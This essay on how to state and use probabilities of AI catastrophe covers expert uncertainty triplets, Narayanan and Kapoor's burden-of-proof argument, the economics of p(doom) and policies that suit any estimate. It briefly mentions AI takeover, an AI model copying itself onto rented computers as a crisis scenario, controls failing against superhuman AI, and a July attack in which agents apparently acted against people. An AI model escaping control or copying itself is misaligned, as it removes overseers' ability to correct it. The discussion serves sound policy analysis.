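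The gap between 17% and 67% comes entirely from not knowing what is on the hidden faces. If you looked at them, belief and plausibility would both equal the probability.

The probability of rolling a star depends on what you assume about the hidden faces. If each is equally likely to be blank or to have a star, the probability is 5/12, or 42%. Laplace's rule gives each hidden face a 2/5 chance of having a star, which makes the probability of rolling one 37%. The best argument for Lohn's method is that belief and plausibility stay at 17% and 67% whatever you assume, because they don't require a guess about the hidden faces.

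For AI he writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1:

[C, N, I]

C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The die would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other quantities follow from these:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts might both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. One has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], which gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. The other has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which gives 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25.

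| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The expert in the top row claims to know everything relevant and thinks the remaining uncertainty is chance, like someone about to roll a die with a star on one in every four faces. The other expert has very little evidence, three times as much of it against catastrophe as for it. A government might respond to the first expert by preparing for a known danger and to the second by paying for research, but if both said only "25%", it couldn't tell them apart.

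Lohn also shows that people with very different probabilities can agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is. He uses figures of 0.1% and 25%, close to those of the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's small debate. The sceptics could have the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both would have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and would disagree only about how strong the evidence against it is and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the two groups for such triplets, so this is only a possibility.

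The formula for probability gives strange results when ignorance is high. If the second expert's triplet lost its small amount of contrary evidence and became [0.001, 0, 0.999], her probability of catastrophe would jump from 25% to 100%, although she would still know almost nothing. If she instead divided her ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, either triplet would give about 50%. The three numbers are therefore more informative than the probability calculated from them.

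#### When the rules disagree

Lohn acknowledges that the method has serious problems when combining several experts' views. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. An analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance or evidence against catastrophe, and then choose a rule for combining the views. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the experts' numbers together, but Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts that part as ignorance.

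If the remainders are evidence against catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule divides the first two numbers by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

| Meaning of the remainders | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
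|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

If two experts say 15% and 20%, the combined belief can therefore be 3% or 32%, depending on the rule. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI researchers have mostly read the same papers. When experts share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric averaging, which here would give a belief of about 17%.

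The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed how badly Dempster's rule can fail. One doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. A tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so the rule makes it 100% certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Lohn concedes that no rule is right for every case. He also admits that belief and plausibility are attempts to put numbers on something unknowable, and that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He hopes there will never be enough catastrophes to test which is more accurate, and says his main aim is to communicate the risk better.

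It is also unclear what would make an expert's certainty 0.001 instead of 0.01, because evidence about AI has no natural unit to count, as a die has faces. The word "plausibility" may mislead people too. A headline that an AI catastrophe is "99.7% plausible" would sound like a prediction that it will happen, when it means only that there is hardly any evidence against it. Lohn expects that such large numbers could lead governments to take stronger action, but a government that acted because it misread the number would be making a mistake.

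His practical advice avoids most of these problems. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert can answer both questions in ordinary sentences, without triplets or rules for combining them.

### Two claims, rewritten

Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" within the next decade expresses alarm but is incomplete. For comparison, suppose a sceptic answers only that the risk is "essentially zero".

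| Part | "More than 10% within the next decade" | "Essentially zero" |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans; by what route is unknown | Unknown |
| Date | By September 2036 | Unknown |
| Conditions and precautions | Unknown | Unknown |
| Number | Above 10%; upper limit unknown | Very low; how low is unknown |
| Confidence in the number | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evidence | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence; how this leads to 10% is unknown | Unknown |
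| What would change it | Unknown | Unknown |

Written out in full, the alarmed claim becomes:

Hubinger personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will kill every human by September 2036. His upper limit, how he thinks AI would do this, how confident he is in the figure and what would change it are all unknown. It is also unknown whether the estimate assumes that governments or companies take new precautions, or that someone builds superintelligence. One apparent reason for the estimate is that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning such a system, but how he gets from there to 10% is unknown.

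The dismissive claim becomes:

Suppose someone says there is a very low chance that AI will cause a disaster. "Very low" could mean 1%, one in a million or less, and "disaster" could mean extinction, a smaller catastrophe or a loss of control. The speaker also hasn't said what period the estimate covers, what precautions it assumes, what evidence supports it, how confident they are in it or what would change it.

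Until the sceptic is more specific, nobody can tell how much the two speakers disagree. If the sceptic means a 1% chance of extinction by 2036, Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times as high; if the sceptic means one in a million, it is more than 100,000 times as high. If the sceptic is talking only about today's AI systems, the two may not disagree much, because Hubinger also calls the risk from those systems low.

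## What can be decided while the probability stays in dispute?

Governments can't wait for Evan Hubinger and his critics to agree on a probability, because companies are building more capable AI systems in the meantime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can count, calculate or check the chance of extinction by AI, and they also have a political reason for keeping such estimates out of public policy.

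Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government may limit people's freedom only if it can explain why. They rely on a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who bans the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, must therefore give the people who benefit from them reasons they can examine. An expert's estimate of 10% is not enough if the expert can't explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them.

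They conclude that the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes a restriction, so they list ways forecasters might exaggerate the risk and deliberately leave out ways forecasters might underestimate it. They would want the same scrutiny of a low estimate if somebody used it to justify restrictions.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes a sliding scale for how much justification an intervention needs. An intervention is more "extraordinary" if it responds to a harm that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency decree banning open models would do all three and need a very strong justification. A law requiring companies to report accidents would need much less. As a warning, the essay cites US export restrictions on encryption software,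 which the government imposed because criminals might use the software and later dropped. Encryption now protects online banking.

### Replies to the burden of proof

The argument works well against a bare probability, but a government can also justify a law without giving one. It could point to the July attack on Hugging Face and explain why it wants outside checks on similar tests, and citizens could examine that reasoning.

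Who is restricting whom is also debatable, because a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Drug laws put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, who has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. A manufacturer can do this by running trials, but no trial could show that a future superintelligence will never escape control. A strict version of the rule would therefore amount to a ban on such systems. So the choice of who has to prove their case may settle the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence.

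Several readers replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty also weakens their own claim that restricting AI would increase the risk. A government that does nothing is also making a choice that has consequences for people.

A Metaculus staff member, writing in a personal capacity in 2024, argued that people who reject numerical estimates still use them without saying so. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" and that suit a range of estimates. But calling a risk "negligible" is an estimate, and a range has upper and lower limits. Brookings also relied on a forecast that plenty of time remained when it advised policymakers in 2025 to put more urgent harms first.

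This reply shows that nobody can avoid judging likelihood, but not that the published estimates are good enough to base a law on. An official who says she is using 2% has no better evidence than one who uses it without saying so, though her critics can at least see the figure and dispute it.

### What the number changes

With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Many people would think of both probabilities as simply low. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, even called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which means 1.2 billion expected deaths.

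To see when the difference matters, suppose a government will spend up to $1 million to save one life. The table shows what it would pay per expected life saved for three imaginary measures.

| Measure | Cost | Effect on the risk | Cost per life if the risk is 1% | Cost per life if the risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better emergency planning | $1 billion | Falls by a tenth | $125 | $12,500 |
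| Large research programme | $100 billion | Falls by a tenth | $12,500 | $1.25 million |
| Long pause in AI development | $10 trillion | Falls by half | $250,000 | $25 million |

The emergency planning is worth its cost whether the probability is 1% or 0.01%, so the government can pay for it without settling the dispute. The other two measures are worth their cost only at the higher probability.

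The same arithmetic can show what probability a decision implies. If the government turns down the research programme, it is acting as though the risk were below 0.0125%, or as though the programme wouldn't work. The second possibility matters because the effects in the table are as hard to estimate as the risk itself. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions tend to increase the danger, the pause would cost $10 trillion and raise the risk.

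### Pascal's wager

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if his existence is unlikely, because an infinite reward outweighs anything finite they give up. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. Some people count the loss from extinction as including everyone who might have lived later.

Suppose that 10 million billion people could still be born. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is then an expected loss of 10 million lives, more than is at stake in almost any other problem a government deals with. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from one in a trillion, and someone can make either one outweigh other problems by inventing a larger future population. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with a mugger who has no weapon. He asks for your wallet and promises to come back with a fantastic reward.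 If you doubt him, he promises more, until the expected value of handing over the wallet is positive.

The method can also justify opposite actions. Someone could claim a one-in-a-billion chance that stopping AI would doom humanity, because a future AI would have prevented a deadly pandemic. With stakes this large, the choice of policy depends on which of two invented probabilities is slightly bigger.

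People take a 1% or 10% risk seriously everywhere else. They insure their houses against fires that are much less likely, and would refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. The eight billion people already alive are reason enough to act on such a risk, without counting trillions of unborn people. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that if the risk of a catastrophe were 1%, governments should spend vastly more on preventing it and consider stopping AI development.

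They don't accept that anyone has good grounds for the 1%, and a higher number doesn't answer that objection. Someone may say 1% only because it feels like the lowest respectable answer, like titotal's imaginary friend who gave the Yellowstone volcano 5%. The number is then as unsupported as the mugger's promise, but multiplying it by the large stakes still gives an enormous expected loss. Even if the risk is 10%, it doesn't follow that any particular measure has a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe. A research grant might reduce the risk by one part in a billion. Small effects are not a problem in themselves, since a seat belt is very unlikely to save your life on any one journey, but we know from accident records that seat belts work.

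Advocates who put the risk at 10% can therefore leave future generations out of the calculation and focus on defending that estimate. If they would demand the same policy at one in a billion, their argument doesn't depend on the 10%, and the Pascal objection applies in full.

### How much risk would faster growth be worth?

The Metaculus staff member also suggested asking what level of risk a policymaker would accept. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculated an answer in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They imagine a well-meaning planner who chooses between two futures. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. With a takeover, AI makes the important decisions and consumption grows by as much as 30% a year, but there is a probability p that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once.

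The planner measures wellbeing with a standard formula in economics:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

C is consumption and θ (theta) is risk aversion, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ equals 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. The planner adds up wellbeing over all future years, giving each year a little less weight than the one before, and counts extinction as zero. If W₀ is the total without a takeover and W₁ the total with a perfectly aligned AI, she is indifferent when

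W₀ = (1 − p) × W₁

With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest risk she accepts depends almost entirely on θ.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which they consider realistic given studies of how individuals behave. If the chance of extinction at takeover were 0.38% (the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament) or 3% (the AI experts' median), a planner with a θ of 1.5 would refuse, while one with a θ of 1 would accept. A dispute about values can therefore matter more than the dispute about the probability. The tournament forecasts were not conditional on a takeover, so the conditional figures would be higher.

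The figure of 0.28% is low because wellbeing has a ceiling. At a θ of 1.5, wellbeing is 2 × (1 − 1/√C), which can never reach 2. C is consumption, measured in multiples of a subsistence level at which life is worth no more than extinction. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which puts their wellbeing at 1.99, or 99.5% of the maximum. Unlimited consumption could add only half a percent, so a risk of extinction much above half a percent is never worth taking.

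That starting point is questionable, because it implies that someone who spends $47,000 a year could subsist on one dollar a year. If today's consumption were instead 100 times subsistence, the same equations would give an acceptable risk of about 6%, more than 20 times as high. Growiec and Prettner describe their main conclusion as robust, but the exact threshold depends heavily on this assumption.

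Other assumptions affect the result in opposite ways. The planner cares only about consumption, so she places no value on AI curing diseases, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that counting longer lives would make the gamble more attractive. They also assume that very fast growth requires AI to take over, because human decisions would slow the economy down. If AI under human control could deliver much of the same growth, there would be less reason to accept any risk. In a version where extinction is certain but delayed, the baseline planner accepts the takeover only if humanity survives for at least 196 more years.

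They also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk completely. With a θ of 1, she would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They add that even at Yann LeCun's estimate of under 0.01%, she would give up at least 10% of consumption. But that last figure assumes that a takeover has already happened and the remaining risk is about 2%. For a risk of 0.01%, their formula gives roughly 0.2% of consumption, or about $39 billion a year for the United States alone.

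That is still far more than the roughly $50 million they say the world spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Their claim that society spends too little holds even after the correction, provided that money can buy safety. In the model, the planner pays for guaranteed safety, which no laboratory offers.

### Measures that suit every estimate

Some policies are worth having whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor listed several with three of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Their joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), supports independent audits of AI systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and openness from AI companies about their safety measures. All five also agree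 that present AI systems should not control critical infrastructure on their own.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a way to find more such measures. They note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease, such as COVID-19, that people could spread without symptoms. They therefore collect very different scenarios, such as an AI model copying itself onto rented computers, and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each, rather than preparing for the most likely one. They call an ability "no-regret" if it helps in many scenarios without causing serious harm.

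In their pilot, the abilities to put institutions in charge of a response and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy. Governments could prepare for both cheaply by deciding in advance which agency leads in each kind of crisis. The team rated 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, so the ranking is only illustrative.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers objected that policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. The pilot supports this concern. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only abilities that would change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use came first with 32%. The measures easiest to agree on may not be the ones that matter most in an emergency. Choosing the scenarios also involves a hidden judgement about likelihood, since a list full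 of cyberattacks will favour defences against cyberattacks.

Resilience, the policy Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, has a similar limit, since it is much more convincing as a defence against criminals using a chatbot than against a rogue general intelligence. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a biological weapon, whether or not the builder uses AI, and they admit that governments have invested too little in such defences. But the *AI 2027* group expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

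### Commitments with a trigger

A company can also promise to take a specific precaution if its models show a particular ability. For example, it might agree to stop releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) if tests show that the model can plan a major cyberattack. People can agree on that precaution even if they disagree about when, or whether, a model will have the ability.

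Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known commitment of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues report that its February 2026 version makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking verifiable measures. The condition is understandable, because a company that pauses alone loses business and may not make the world safer, but if every company waits for the others, none will pause.

They also object that companies set different thresholds and that outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one. They argue that governments should verify and enforce the companies' promises, which requires officials with the necessary legal powers and skills. A trigger also works only if somebody recognises it, and OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before the July attack without understanding them. Triggers still require judgement about risk, because whoever sets the threshold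 has to decide how dangerous an ability is. If they set it too high, the response will come too late.

### Paying for evidence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. The imaginary measures above show where evidence would be worth most. Suppose the government considers risks of 1% and 0.01% equally likely. The $10 trillion pause would produce a net gain equivalent to $30 trillion in the first case and a net loss of $9.6 trillion in the second. The pause is worthwhile on average, but research that revealed the true risk would prevent the loss half the time, so it would be worth up to $4.8 trillion. The same research would be worth nothing for the decision about emergency planning, which the government should pay for in either case.

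Research funding is of limited use if the company being investigated decides what the researchers can see. In a small example from 2026, METR's investigation of the July attack produced detailed evidence about what the agents were trying to do, but only on the questions that METR's agreement with OpenAI covered.

A more basic objection is that the evidence may not narrow the range. The *Common Ground* essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. If they expect the same things over the next few years, we won't learn during that time who is right. The two groups said they were working on measurements that could distinguish between their predicted futures earlier. Until such measurements exist, a government that postpones every costly precaution is acting as though the low estimate were correct.
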